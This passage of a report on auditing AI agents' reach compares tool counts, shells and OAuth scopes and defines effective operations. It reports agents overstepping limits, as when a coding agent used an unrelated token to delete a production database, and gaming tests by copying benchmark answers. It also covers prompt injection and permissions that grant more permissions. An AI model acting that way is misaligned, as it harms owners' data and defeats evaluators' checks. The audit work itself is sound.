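| ServiceNow | 83 | 18.5% | 69.4% | 77.0% |
| GitLab | 81 | 47.9% | 81.4% | 71.3% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 62.8% | 72.5% | 70.0% |

A terminal is a window or program for using a shell. One task was to order an iPad Pro. The agent with 83 tools found the item in the catalogue, but none of its tools could place an order, so it created a support ticket and failed. The agent with the terminal sent a badly formatted request and tried some addresses that didn't exist, but eventually placed the order.

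ERPNext had the fewest tools and the smallest gap between the MCP tools and the terminal. Its seven tools include generic ones for creating, reading, updating and deleting any type of document, so one of them can replace many specialised tools on the other platforms. The tasks differ between platforms, so comparisons between rows are only suggestive. But the model and tasks are the same within each row, and many of the failures on ServiceNow came from missing operations.

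*We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, a post by the web hosting company Vercel, describes a smaller case. An agent that answered employees' questions about company data had 17 tools. The developers replaced 16 of them with a shell, and the agent went from answering four of five test questions to answering all five. Five questions are too few to show that the agent improved, but they show that it could manage without the 16 tools. The post says the new agent has a single tool, but the code lists two, because the developers kept the tool for querying the database. Presumably they kept it because the shell, which ran in a sandbox with copies of the documentation, couldn't reach the database.

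*MCPWorld* (2025) took the shell away from agents but left their other tools. The agents that worked through MCP tools then succeeded less often, including on the hardest tasks. With the shell, agents sometimes took shortcuts that skipped steps the benchmark checked for. The study therefore warns that shell access can distort comparisons between benchmarks.

### Coverage depends on the environment, and its use depends on the model

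A shell can do the work of another tool even if the model is bad at using the shell. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compared agents that answered questions about a collection of GitHub issues, such as how many open ones mention security. One agent queried a database, another used a shell on the same data in files, and a third had only simple tools for searching and reading the files.

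The database agent got 100% of the answers right, the file-tool agent 63.0% and the shell agent 52.7%. In principle, the shell can do everything the simple file tools can, yet the agent did worse with it and took more than three times as long. This was partly because commands that should have taken milliseconds timed out after ten seconds, and five of the expected answers needed correcting. After Braintrust, the company that ran the test, and its partners fixed these problems, the gap narrowed considerably. An agent with both the shell and the database then reached 100% consistently.

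An extra tool can make an agent perform worse. In a preliminary run of *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a personal computer, GPT-5.5 lost about 24 points when it was given a shell without guidance. Agents tended to find an answer through the shell and stop, without doing the requested work in the on-screen applications, so the researchers added a hint to use the shell for read-only work.

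The shell hadn't removed any actions, so only the agent's skill fell. An auditor should therefore record what a shell can do, even if today's model uses it badly.

The environment, by contrast, changes the coverage itself. Suppose a shell runs in a sealed container, which is an isolated part of a computer with its own files and no network connection. The agent can write an email there but can't send it. In that container, the shell doesn't cover even Gmail's `create_draft` tool, because the draft has to reach Google.

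To find out what a general-purpose tool can reach, inspect four things.

| Inspect | What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Which folders the tool can read and write, and whether they hold other people's data or the agent's own settings | An agent that can edit its settings may be able to add tools |
| Network | Which addresses it can contact, including those on the internal network | Without a connection, a shell can't replace tools for online services |
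| Credentials within reach | Any keys, passwords or logged-in sessions in files, environment variables or the browser | A key left in a settings file works for the agent as well as for its owner |
| Installed programs | Which languages, libraries and command-line tools are available | Without suitable software, a shell can't easily create a spreadsheet |

An agent's programs, its ability to install more, and its credentials have to be considered together. Removing `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, makes little difference if the agent can still send them with Python. A missing program may not matter either if the agent can download and install it. Finding a credential doesn't show which operations it permits, and working that out takes a separate step.

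The same questions apply to other general-purpose tools. What a browser can do depends on which websites the user is logged in to, and what a database query tool can do depends on the privileges of its database account. A read-only account limits the tool to looking things up. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an account with enough privileges can run programs on the database server, so a query tool using that account may be able to do the work of a shell on that machine.

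The experiments by Mak and colleagues show why it is better to inspect the environment than to trust its description. On APEX-Agents, the shell had restrictions on files and running time, and the system removed environment variables, where programs often keep credentials. On TheAgentCompany, the researchers found during development that agents with a shell were cheating. Some downloaded the benchmark's scoring scripts from its public repository and copied the answers. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them questions. Nobody had listed these actions among the agents' capabilities, but access to the network and the files made them possible. The researchers then blocked access to the repository and encrypted the coworkers' information.

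Blocking a single address closes one known route but leaves the others open. A list of permitted addresses is easier to audit because the agent can reach only the addresses on it.

### How common general-purpose tools are

Stein's study of 177,436 public MCP tools has the largest count of general-purpose tools. General-purpose tools made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of the downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the 16 months of the study. Servers that let agents act as well as read or analyse accounted for 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers.

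A raw tool count also gives general-purpose servers less weight than a count of servers would. They made up about 21% of the published servers but held only 14.3% of the tools, an average of roughly six tools each, compared with ten for narrow servers.

The 14.3% figure is based on all the tools in the study, but the 45.4% figure is based only on the servers that Stein could match to download records, about one in five (3,854 of 19,388). These records don't include remotely hosted servers or copies that a company already keeps. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies use every day.

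A download represents an installation, so it doesn't show that an agent called any tools. To estimate tool use from server downloads, the study counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a browser server with 21 tools therefore adds 21 uses, even if the agent never opens a page.

The label is uncertain. Stein had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify each server as a whole and gave every tool on it the same label. Six experts each classified 100 servers, and 72% of their answers matched the model's. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.3, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Stein calls this level of agreement fair. With this much disagreement, the true share of general-purpose tools could differ quite a bit from 14.3%.

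Some of the disagreement probably comes from the definition. For Stein, a general-purpose tool is one that gives access to an open environment, such as the web or a whole file system. The definition used for coverage looks at the input instead, and requires a program, a command or free navigation. The two often agree, but not always:

| Tool | By Stein's definition | By its input |
|---|---|---|
| Shell or browser | general-purpose | general-purpose |
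| Tool that reads a file from any folder | general-purpose | narrow |
| Internet search | general-purpose | narrow |
| Free SQL queries on an internal database | narrow | general-purpose |
| Cloudflare's `execute` | probably narrow, since it reaches one company's API | general-purpose, within that API |

Labelling whole servers widens the difference. DesktopCommander, an example in the labelling model's instructions, has one tool that runs any command and another that stops a running process. Both count as general-purpose, though the second can't replace anything else on the server. The instructions also label a collection of servers with almost no documentation as general-purpose. If the model often followed that example, it would have inflated the general-purpose share.

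Stein's definition suits a government that wants to know whether agents are moving into environments where anything might happen. A tool's input is more useful for correcting a tool count, because a tool that only reads files can't replace the other tools on the list, however many folders it can open. The 14.3% therefore doesn't estimate how many tools can do the work of others. To get that figure, someone would have to label each tool from its input schema, then check what it can reach on the computer where it runs.

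## Working out what a permission scope allows

OAuth 2.0 sets out how a program requests scopes and how a service grants them, but it leaves the meaning of each scope to the provider. One provider may define a scope that allows a single operation, while another defines one that gives access to the whole account. An auditor who finds that an agent's token carries a single scope therefore cannot tell from the count how much access the token gives. Comparing two scope counts makes sense only after someone has worked out what the scopes allow.

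Expanding each permission scope into a list of operations shows what it allows. Some providers, including Google, publish enough information to do this exactly.

### Expanding Gmail's scopes into operations

Google publishes a machine-readable description of the Gmail API for software that helps programmers send requests. The revision dated 13 April 2026 defines 14 scopes and 79 operations, which Google calls methods. It lists the scopes that each operation accepts, and a token needs only one of them to perform the operation. Five scopes allow sending a message, two allow moving a message to the trash, and only one allows permanently deleting a message.

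Expanding a scope means going through all 79 operations and keeping those that accept it. The table shows the results for eight of the 14 scopes, with GET requests counted as reads and everything else counted in the next column.

| Scope | Main use | Reads | Other operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.send` | sending mail | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `gmail.insert` | adding messages to the mailbox without sending them | 0 | 2 | 2 |
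| `gmail.labels` | viewing and editing labels | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| `gmail.compose` | managing drafts and sending mail | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| `gmail.metadata` | viewing headers and labels, without the text of messages | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| `gmail.readonly` | viewing messages and settings | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| All six scopes above | | 30 | 13 | 43 |
| `gmail.modify` | reading, writing, sending and organising mail | 30 | 20 | 50 |
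| Full access | all of `gmail.modify`, plus permanent deletion | 30 | 23 | 53 |

The totals for the six narrow scopes add up to 59, but together they allow only 43 different operations, because some operations accept several of them. In symbols, write *O*(*s*) for the set of operations that a scope *s* allows. A token with scopes *s*₁ to *s*ₙ allows

*O*(*s*₁) ∪ *O*(*s*₂) ∪ … ∪ *O*(*s*ₙ),

and the size of this union is the number to record. Adding up the separate totals would count the sending of a message twice, for example, since both `gmail.send` and `gmail.compose` allow it.

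`gmail.modify` alone allows all 43 operations that the six narrow scopes allow together, plus seven more that change the labels on existing messages and conversations or move them into and out of the trash. Replacing the six scopes with `gmail.modify` therefore reduces the agent's scope count from six to one but raises the number of operations from 43 to 50.

A scope's name is a poor guide to what it allows. The name `gmail.modify` doesn't indicate that the scope allows sending mail, and Google's short description, "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account", doesn't mention moving mail to the trash. `gmail.compose` sounds like a scope for writing, but it also allows sending. The office assistant has two Gmail scopes, which cover reading and composing. If they are `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, its token allows 37 operations, two of which send mail, even though its only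 mail tool saves drafts.

Full access adds just three operations to `gmail.modify`. They permanently delete a message, a batch of messages or a whole conversation, without going through the trash. Google tells developers to request full access only if their program needs this. The count rises only from 50 to 53, but most people would still call this the most serious step in the table. But the gap is smaller than it looks if nobody is watching the account, because an agent with `gmail.modify` can move every message to the trash, where Gmail deletes them after 30 days.

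The totals need some care in other ways too.

- The type of request only roughly separates reading from writing. The two "other" operations in `gmail.readonly` start and stop notifications about changes to the mailbox. They don't alter any mail.
- The same operation can return different things under different scopes. Both `gmail.metadata` and `gmail.readonly` allow an agent to fetch a message, but with `gmail.metadata` it gets only the headers and labels. It can't search the mailbox by keyword either.
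- "Full access" leaves out 26 of the 79 operations, all of which change settings. One of them creates a filter, which can forward incoming mail to another address. Eighteen of the 26 accept a separate scope for basic settings, and the other eight need a scope that Google reserves for administrators.
- Full access also allows things that the API's description doesn't include. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, it covers IMAP, SMTP and POP3, the older protocols that ordinary mail programs use to fetch and send mail. An agent using one of these can act on the mailbox without calling any of the 79 operations.

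As with Cloudflare's API, the total can grow without anyone changing the agent. This happens whenever Google adds an operation that accepts an existing scope, so the date of the revision belongs next to the count.

### On GitHub, a longer list can mean less power

GitHub has two permission systems. The older one uses scopes, the best known of which is `repo`. A repository is a project's folder of code and its history. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes `repo` as full access to public and private repositories. That includes reading and changing code, inviting collaborators and managing webhooks, which are automatic messages sent to other services when something happens in a repository. Less obviously, `repo` also covers things that belong to an organisation, such as its projects and team membership.

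Users create personal access tokens for themselves, usually for a script or a tool. GitHub (2022) introduced a newer, fine-grained type with over 50 separate permissions. GitHub now calls the older type "classic". Users can set each permission on a fine-grained token to no access, read-only, or read and write, and can limit the token to particular repositories.

Suppose an agent has to read the code of one project and reply to bug reports about it. Here is what a user might grant under each system:

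| | Classic token | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 1: `repo` | 3: read basic repository information, read code, read and write issues |
| Repositories | every one the user can access | the one project |
| Code | read and write | read |
| Collaborators and webhooks | can change them | no access |

The fine-grained token has three times as many entries as the other token but allows far less. Scope counts from the two systems can't be compared, and an auditor who ranked these two agents by number of entries would wrongly conclude that the agent with the fine-grained token can do more.

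A developer using the older system can't avoid this by choosing scopes more carefully. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that OAuth apps can't request read-only access to source code. An app that only needs to read private code therefore has to request `repo`, which also lets it change the code. The narrower scopes in the same family don't help. For example, `repo:status` lets an app report whether a test passed but gives it no access to the code. An agent with several scopes like this could still do less than an agent with only `repo`.

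As with Gmail, full access doesn't cover everything. Deleting a repository requires the `delete_repo` scope, and adding or changing the files that define automated jobs requires a separate scope, with some exceptions.

The scope count on GitHub can also change while access stays the same. If an app requests `user`, `gist` and `user:email`, GitHub saves only the first two, because `user` already includes `user:email`. The count is therefore three in the app's request but two on the token. A token with no scopes can still read public information, so a count of zero doesn't mean that the agent has no access.

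It is better to count from the token than from the request, for another reason as well. Users can approve less than an app asked for, or reduce the scopes later. GitHub returns the token's actual scopes in a header with each response, and a second header lists the scopes that the operation accepts. An auditor can therefore expand a classic token by looking up or trying operations one at a time, though it is slower than reading Google's list. (Harmless read requests are a sensible way to do the trying.)

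### Permissions that grant other permissions

Expanding a scope into a list of operations shows what a token allows today. Some permissions let their holder obtain more permissions, so the list can seriously underestimate what the holder can do.

Microsoft Graph is the API for Microsoft's cloud services, including Outlook mail, Teams and the directory of an organisation's users. Its `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` permission lets a program manage which permissions other programs hold for any API in the organisation, including Microsoft Graph itself. Microsoft warns in its documentation that a program with this permission can grant itself additional privileges.

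An agent whose only permission is to manage permission assignments can't read anyone's mail. But it could assign itself permission to read every mailbox in the organisation, request a new token that includes that permission, and then read the mail. Its scope count at the start is one, and expanding that scope into operations gives only a short list for managing assignments, so neither measure shows that the agent could gain access to the mailboxes.

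To measure such a permission, an auditor has to include every permission the agent could use it to obtain. The auditor starts with *P*₀, the set of permissions the agent holds, and adds everything that *P*₀ lets the agent grant itself to get *P*₁. The auditor then repeats this step with each new set until a round adds nothing. For an agent with only Gmail's `gmail.send`, the first round adds nothing. For the Microsoft permission, the first round adds every permission that Microsoft Graph offers to programs acting on their own. It seems sensible to report the permissions held and the permissions obtainable separately, since obtaining more requires an extra step that an administrator might notice or block.

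Other providers' scopes can lead to more access less directly. GitHub's `codespace` scope lets an app create codespaces, which are development computers in the cloud. GitHub warns that codespaces can expose another token, possibly with different scopes, and it gives the same warning about the scope for changing automated jobs. An agent with either scope may therefore obtain a credential that nobody granted it directly. The `write:public_key` scope lets its holder add a new key to the user's account, and that key is itself a credential.

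A scope may also let an agent give access to someone else. Gmail's administrator scope includes an operation for adding a delegate, a person who can read, send and delete mail in the user's account. GitHub's `repo` scope lets an agent change a repository's collaborators. Adding someone doesn't give the agent any new operations, but an outsider who controls the added account keeps access after the agent's token expires. An auditor should flag these operations even though they look ordinary in a list.

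### Five questions about any scope

An auditor needs to know more about a scope than how many operations it allows. The table lists five questions that cover most of the rest, with an example for each.

| Question | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations does it allow? | The API's machine-readable description, or the documentation for each operation | `gmail.modify` allows sending and trashing mail |
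| On which resources? | Whether the token covers an account, an organisation or a single project | A classic GitHub token reaches every repository that the user can access |
| For how long? | The token's expiry date, and whether the client can renew it without the user | A classic GitHub token can last indefinitely if someone keeps using it |
| On whose behalf? | Whether the agent acts as a particular user or as a program with its own rights | `admin:org` gives administrative access only if the user owns the organisation |
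| Can it grant more access? | Operations that assign permissions, create credentials or add people | `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` |

The resources matter because a list of operations doesn't show how much data the agent can reach. A token that can read one repository allows the same operations as a token that can read a thousand. Their breadth is also the same if one counts kinds of effect, but anyone judging the agent would want to know how many repositories it can read. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that a classic token covers every repository in the user's organisations as well as the personal ones. The token would presumably cover a new repository as soon as the user gains access to it.

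Time limits also vary a lot. GitHub removes personal access tokens that have been idle for a year, but an agent that runs every night won't lose its token this way. Some of Gmail's scopes work only while the user is interacting with an add-on, so an agent can't use them unattended.

A scope list doesn't show whose behalf the agent acts on, which can change the answers to all the other questions. GitHub scopes can limit what a user is already able to do, but never add to it. If an intern and the head of engineering each connect the same agent with the same scopes, the head of engineering's agent may be able to do much more. A program that acts on its own isn't limited by a user's access, and Google lets some programs act for any user in a company if an administrator approves.

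Surapani and colleagues propose a similar set of questions in their review, but they also ask what task the access is for. Most scopes can't specify a task. A user may create a token for a single purpose and even name it accordingly, but the provider checks only whether the token allows the operation. This limitation harmed a small software company in April 2026.

### A token for web domains that could delete a database

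PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses, and the hosting company Railway ran its database. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent at PocketOS (Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the production database, which customers were using.

The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a copy of a trade-press article, gives the founder's account. (It dates the event to Friday 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday.) The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched the code, found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to delete the volume with a single request. The volume turned out to hold the production data.

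PocketOS had created that token to manage custom domains, the web addresses at which customers find a site. The founder, Jer Crane, complained that nothing had warned him the token also allowed everything else. The article blames Railway's design, which gave every token made for its command-line program the same blanket permissions.

Railway's account comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. It describes four levels of access:

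1. An account token reaches everything in the account, across all its workspaces.
2. A workspace token reaches a single workspace.
3. A project token reaches a single project, and the user can narrow it to one environment, such as staging.
4. OAuth gives another company's app the specific permissions that a user has approved.

The token at PocketOS was an account token, the broadest of the four. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed, but concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

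In both accounts, the token could delete the database, and the person creating it could easily miss this. The accounts differ on whether a safer token was available, and Railway's answer is only partly convincing. The first three levels limit *where* a token works, while PocketOS needed a limit on *what* it could do. By Abdelwahab's description, a project token for the production site could presumably still have deleted that site's volume. A project token would have prevented the accident only if the domains and the database were in different projects or environments. Only the OAuth level offers permissions for particular actions, but Railway designed it for other companies' apps, so a developer was unlikely to choose it for their own script.

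After 30 hours, Railway still could not confirm that it could recover anything, and PocketOS was working from a three-month-old backup while it rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. The deletion had made the regular backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster.

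Railway then changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours and the user can undo them in the meantime. Its dashboard already worked this way, but the API had deleted volumes immediately. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to reconsider how users create tokens. The change to deletions makes the same mistake much less severe, but it doesn't reduce the token's breadth. An agent with an account token can still request the deletion of any volume in the account.

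Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server for agents. It issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk and offers a fixed set of tools, which he says makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The first two measures would have helped in this case. The claim about the tools is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS didn't delete the volume with a tool designed for Railway. An agent that has a shell and can find credentials could connect to the new server and still use an old token from a forgotten file.

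Before the accident, an auditor counting scopes would probably have recorded one token for managing domains, or missed it because it wasn't part of the agent's configuration. Asking the five questions would have shown that the token allowed every operation in the account, on every workspace, for a long time and on behalf of the account's owner. PocketOS's intended use of the token didn't limit any of this.

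### What the Model Context Protocol recommends

The security guidance published with the MCP specification advises against broad scopes and recommends starting an agent with a minimal set for low-risk operations, such as finding and reading things. The agent should get further scopes only when it first needs them, through the same "insufficient_scope" response that the office assistant might receive.

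The guidance also lists common mistakes, such as defining a catch-all scope with a name like "full-access" or bundling unrelated permissions to avoid prompting the user again later. Its main argument against broad scopes is that an attacker who steals a token can do everything its scopes allow, and the owner can't cancel the token without interrupting all of the agent's legitimate work. Broad scopes also make logs less informative, because the scope behind an action doesn't show what the user meant to approve.

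An agent's permissions depend heavily on how the server's developer follows this advice. Under the November 2025 revision of the specification, if a server doesn't name the scopes for a request, the client should ask for all the scopes that the server advertises. If the developer advertises every scope the server has, the user may approve all of them at the start. A server that takes an ordinary token from a settings file has whatever permissions that token has.

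Starting an agent with few scopes also complicates the measurement. It might have two scopes on Monday and six by Friday, after the user has approved four prompts, so each count is accurate only for the day it was taken. An auditor who wants a figure that stays accurate for more than a week should record both the scopes granted so far and the full set the server may request, and note that a person has to approve any scopes not yet granted.

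### The burden of finer scopes

People who build these systems reasonably object to this advice because every additional scope is another thing for users to read and developers to get right. A consent screen with 30 precise entries may inform people less than one with three vague entries, and studies of Android phones have found that many users pay little attention to permission screens. If users click through the long list without reading it, the extra scopes complicate the system without making anyone safer.

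Narrow permissions make more work for developers, who have to find out which permission each request needs. An agent with one permission missing may fail halfway through a task. Narrow tokens may also lack some features. GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) announced that the newer tokens had left their trial phase, but a single token still couldn't reach several organisations. The tokens also didn't work with the API for software packages or for outside collaborators contributing to a repository. According to GitHub's current documentation, outside collaborators and users of a few endpoints still need classic tokens. Someone who needs one of those features has to use a classic token, quite possibly with the whole `repo` scope.

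Reviews by the provider can further weaken the incentive to request narrow scopes. Google classes some Gmail scopes as "restricted", and an app that uses one has to pass a stricter verification, with a security assessment if it stores or transmits the data on servers. The restricted scopes include full access, `gmail.readonly` and even `gmail.insert`, which allows only two operations. A developer who has to go through the restricted review either way saves little effort by choosing a narrower scope. `gmail.send` is in a less strict category, so a developer who needs only that scope does get a lighter review. Google also tells developers that users grant limited, clearly described scopes more readily, which would be a commercial reason to prefer them, but it gives no figures.

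The objection applies much more to making users choose from a long list than to having narrow permissions, because a provider can enforce fine distinctions without showing all of them to the user. Railway could, for example, offer a "manage domains" token containing only domain operations. PocketOS would then have faced a simpler choice than the one between four levels of access, and the token would have been unable to delete a volume. The default also matters. The easiest path at Railway produced the broadest token, and adding a fifth or sixth option to the same screen might not have changed that.

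If an agent asks for scopes only when it needs them, users can review the requests over time and see each one next to the task that caused it. But an agent that works overnight can't wait for someone to approve a request, and a user who gets a prompt every few minutes may start approving everything. For unattended work, a narrow set of scopes chosen in advance is probably better.

These drawbacks are no reason to avoid listing the operations each existing scope allows, because the auditor does that work and the user never sees it. A provider can make it easy by publishing which operations accept which scopes, as Google does for Gmail, without changing the scopes. If a provider doesn't publish this, the auditor should assume that a token allows every operation in the API until a test shows otherwise.

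## Combining tools and permissions to find what an agent can actually do

Most actions need both a tool that can request them and a credential that allows them, so an auditor can't measure what an agent can do by adding its tool count to its scope count. The table shows how many ways the office assistant can delete a calendar event, depending on its tools and its token.

| | Token allows only viewing | Token allows deletion |
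|---|---|---|
| Without `delete_event` | 0 | 0 |
| With `delete_event` | 0 | 1 |

An assistant can delete calendar events only if it has both a tool for deleting them and permission to delete them. Since neither adds any ability alone, a score that adds up points for tools and permissions would have to give zero points to each. An assistant with both would then also score zero, even though it can delete events, so no choice of weights makes the sum accurate.

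### Where tools and credentials overlap

The better figure is the number of effective operations. These are the operations that some tool of the agent can express and some credential within that tool's reach allows, plus the ones that need no credential. Write *X*(*t*) for the operations that a tool *t* can express and deliver from where it runs, *O*(*k*) for the operations that a credential *k* allows, and *N* for the operations that need no credential. Then

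effective operations = ⋃ₜ [ *X*(*t*) ∩ ( *N* ∪ ⋃ₖ *O*(*k*) ) ],

where *t* runs over all the agent's tools and *k* over the credentials that the tool *t* can use. To calculate this, go through the tools one at a time. List the operations each can express, and keep those that need no credential or that one of the tool's credentials allows. Then merge the lists and count each operation once.

The office assistant's `create_draft` tool can call one Gmail operation. The assistant's token, which has the scopes for reading and composing, allows 37, including that one. If `list_events` likewise adds one Calendar operation, the assistant has two effective operations, one of which writes.

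The formula pairs each tool with its own credentials because pooling them can count operations the agent can't perform. Suppose an agent uses GitHub through two servers. The first has a tool for merging code but only a read-only token. The second has a full-access token but only a tool for reading issues. The pooled lists include both a merge tool and permission to merge, yet the agent can't merge anything. If the agent also has a shell that can read the second server's settings file, it can take the full-access token and use it to merge code. The auditor therefore has to record where each credential is kept and which tools can read it.

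Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define a similar measure, "effective authority", as the set of operation–resource pairs that an agent can cause, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Their example is a coding assistant that uses GitHub's server with a classic token carrying the `repo` scope. The assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and the tools work in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues of one project, it needs only two read-only tools in one repository.

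In one example, the user has 50 repositories. If every tool worked in every repository, the assistant would have about 2,000 pairs of operations and repositories for a task that needs two. Counting only operations would give 40, compared with the two needed, so the number of resources should be reported too.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the term differently. Its "effective authority" is what an agent may do under the current rules, as opposed to what it is technically capable of. A research agent might be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker even though the rules prohibit it from trading. The order counts as an effective operation if the prohibition is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, because nothing outside the model would stop it. It doesn't count if the broker's system refuses it.

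### Three agents that the tool count ranks backwards

The three agents below are a constructed example.

- Agent A does research. It has 40 read-only tools and 12 read-only scopes. Each tool performs one operation, and the scopes allow all 40.
- Agent B handles mail. It has six narrow writing tools, each of which performs one operation, such as sending a message or saving a draft. The tool server holds a token with one broad mail scope, `gmail.modify`, which allows 50 operations. The agent can't read the token.
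- Agent C manages a company's servers. It has one shell and one token for the company's whole account with a hosting provider. The provider's API has 300 operations, 120 of which write. The shell can read the token and reach the API.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 40 | 6 | 1 |
| Scopes | 12 | 1 | 1 (the whole account) |
| Tools plus scopes | 52 | 7 | 2 |
| Effective operations | 40 | 6 | 300 |
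| Effective writes | 0 | 6 | 120 |

The agents rank A, B, C by tool count and also by the sum of tools and scopes. They rank C, B, A by effective writes. They rank C, A, B by total effective operations, because A can read 40 things and B's tools can't read anything. This is a good reason to report reads and writes separately.

Counting only the operations that B's scopes permit would also have been misleading, because the scopes permit 50 and B can use only six. Suppose B's developer adds a shell with a network connection, which raises the tool count from six to seven. B still has six mail operations if the tool server runs on another computer and keeps the token there, but it has all 50 if the server runs on the same computer and keeps the token in a file that the shell can read.

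If C loses its token and network connection, the number of operations it can perform on other systems falls from 300 to zero, while its tool count stays at one. C can still change or delete files on the computer where it runs.

Removing only the token or only the network connection would be less secure. If C kept only the connection, it could use any service that doesn't require a credential, and it might find a forgotten token, as the agent at PocketOS did. If C kept only the token, it couldn't perform any outside operations, but anyone who reconnected the computer would restore all 120 writes at once.

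Adding a tool or a scope can also mislead a reviewer. If agent A gets a 41st tool that can edit documents, its effective writes stay at zero because all its scopes are read-only. If somebody later grants a scope for editing, the tool starts to work. A reviewer who looked at each change separately would see a tool that does nothing and then a single ordinary scope, so it is safer to recalculate the whole figure after any change to the tools or scopes.

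C's zero also assumes that no other program acts on its files. Suppose a scheduled job on the same computer uploads the contents of a certain folder to the company's website every night. C could then publish a web page by saving a file in that folder, even though it has no token and no network connection.

### What an agent can do through others

Computer security has terms for this difference. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, use "permission" for what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, and "authority" for the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although he still lacks permission. Likewise, C has no permission to publish on the website, but the nightly job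 gives it the authority to do so.

Two commands that both copy a file show how the access a program needs can depend on how it receives its files. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program `cp` receives two names and has to open the files itself. The user could have typed any names, so `cp` needs access to every file the user can open. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no access to any others. On ordinary systems `cat` still runs with all the user's access, but it could do this job without it. Developers have the same choice with agents. They can give an agent a document's name and a token for the whole document store, or have another program open that one document and pass it to the agent.

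An auditor can work out an upper limit on agent B's authority in two ways. An auditor who knows only who can contact whom must assume that each program will do anything it can for anyone who asks. B can contact a server that can perform 50 mail operations, so B might be able to cause all 50. If the auditor also confirms from the server's code that it performs only the six operations in the tool list, the limit falls to six. The lower figure is more useful, but a bug in the server could make it wrong. The higher one holds as long as the token stays the same and the auditor hasn't missed a route. Miller and Shapiro say such a conservative limit gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

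An attacker can gain authority through an agent in the same way. Parkinson and colleagues mention a reported attack in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attacker who wrote the instruction had no permission to read the private code, but the agent did. Surapani and colleagues connect such attacks to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program uses its own access on behalf of someone who isn't entitled to it.

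The attack also needed two operations, reading private code and publishing text. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission to read a document doesn't include permission to transmit it, so a system should check the two separately. But an agent that passes both checks can still read the document and then send it. A list of effective operations includes both, but the auditor has to notice what they allow together.

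An agent can also act through other agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes adding to an agent's own actions those of every agent it can influence. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads or the two can communicate directly, and if the connection scores above a threshold the organisation chooses. Parisel treats direct communication as influence in both directions, because a reply can carry instructions just as a request can.

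Suppose A can exchange messages with B, and B with C, and both connections pass the threshold. A's exposure then includes B's six writes and C's 120, for a total of 126. Since influence runs both ways, B and C also get 126, so the measure can't rank the three agents. Parisel describes the result as exposure and doesn't claim that A can make C do anything. It seems best to report exposure beside the effective operations, for example as "0 writes directly, up to 126 through other agents".

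### No method can find every leak

So far the permissions have stayed fixed, but an agent can sometimes obtain new ones. The round-by-round procedure shows what an agent could obtain through the Microsoft permission that assigns others. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no single method can determine this for every system.

The model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access. Each cell contains rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed list of commands can change the table. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys a row or column. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right "leaks" when a command puts it in a cell that didn't contain it. The problem is to decide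 whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a particular right.

The proof builds a table that behaves like a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a user in the table. Every user owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the user has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the user at the position the machine is reading.
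3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that removes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user.
4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state. So no algorithm can decide for every system of permissions whether a right can leak. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

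This rules out a checker that takes any system at all and always gives a correct answer. It doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system, and sometimes the answer is easy. In an example from Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, a user called alice owns one file, nobody has the right to read anything, and there are six commands. Only one of them can add a "read" right, and the person granting it must already have that right. Nobody does, so nobody ever will. The right "own" does leak, because alice can create a new file and own it, but this is harmless. (Tripunitara and Li also found two errors in the arguments of the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. The undecidability result survived.)

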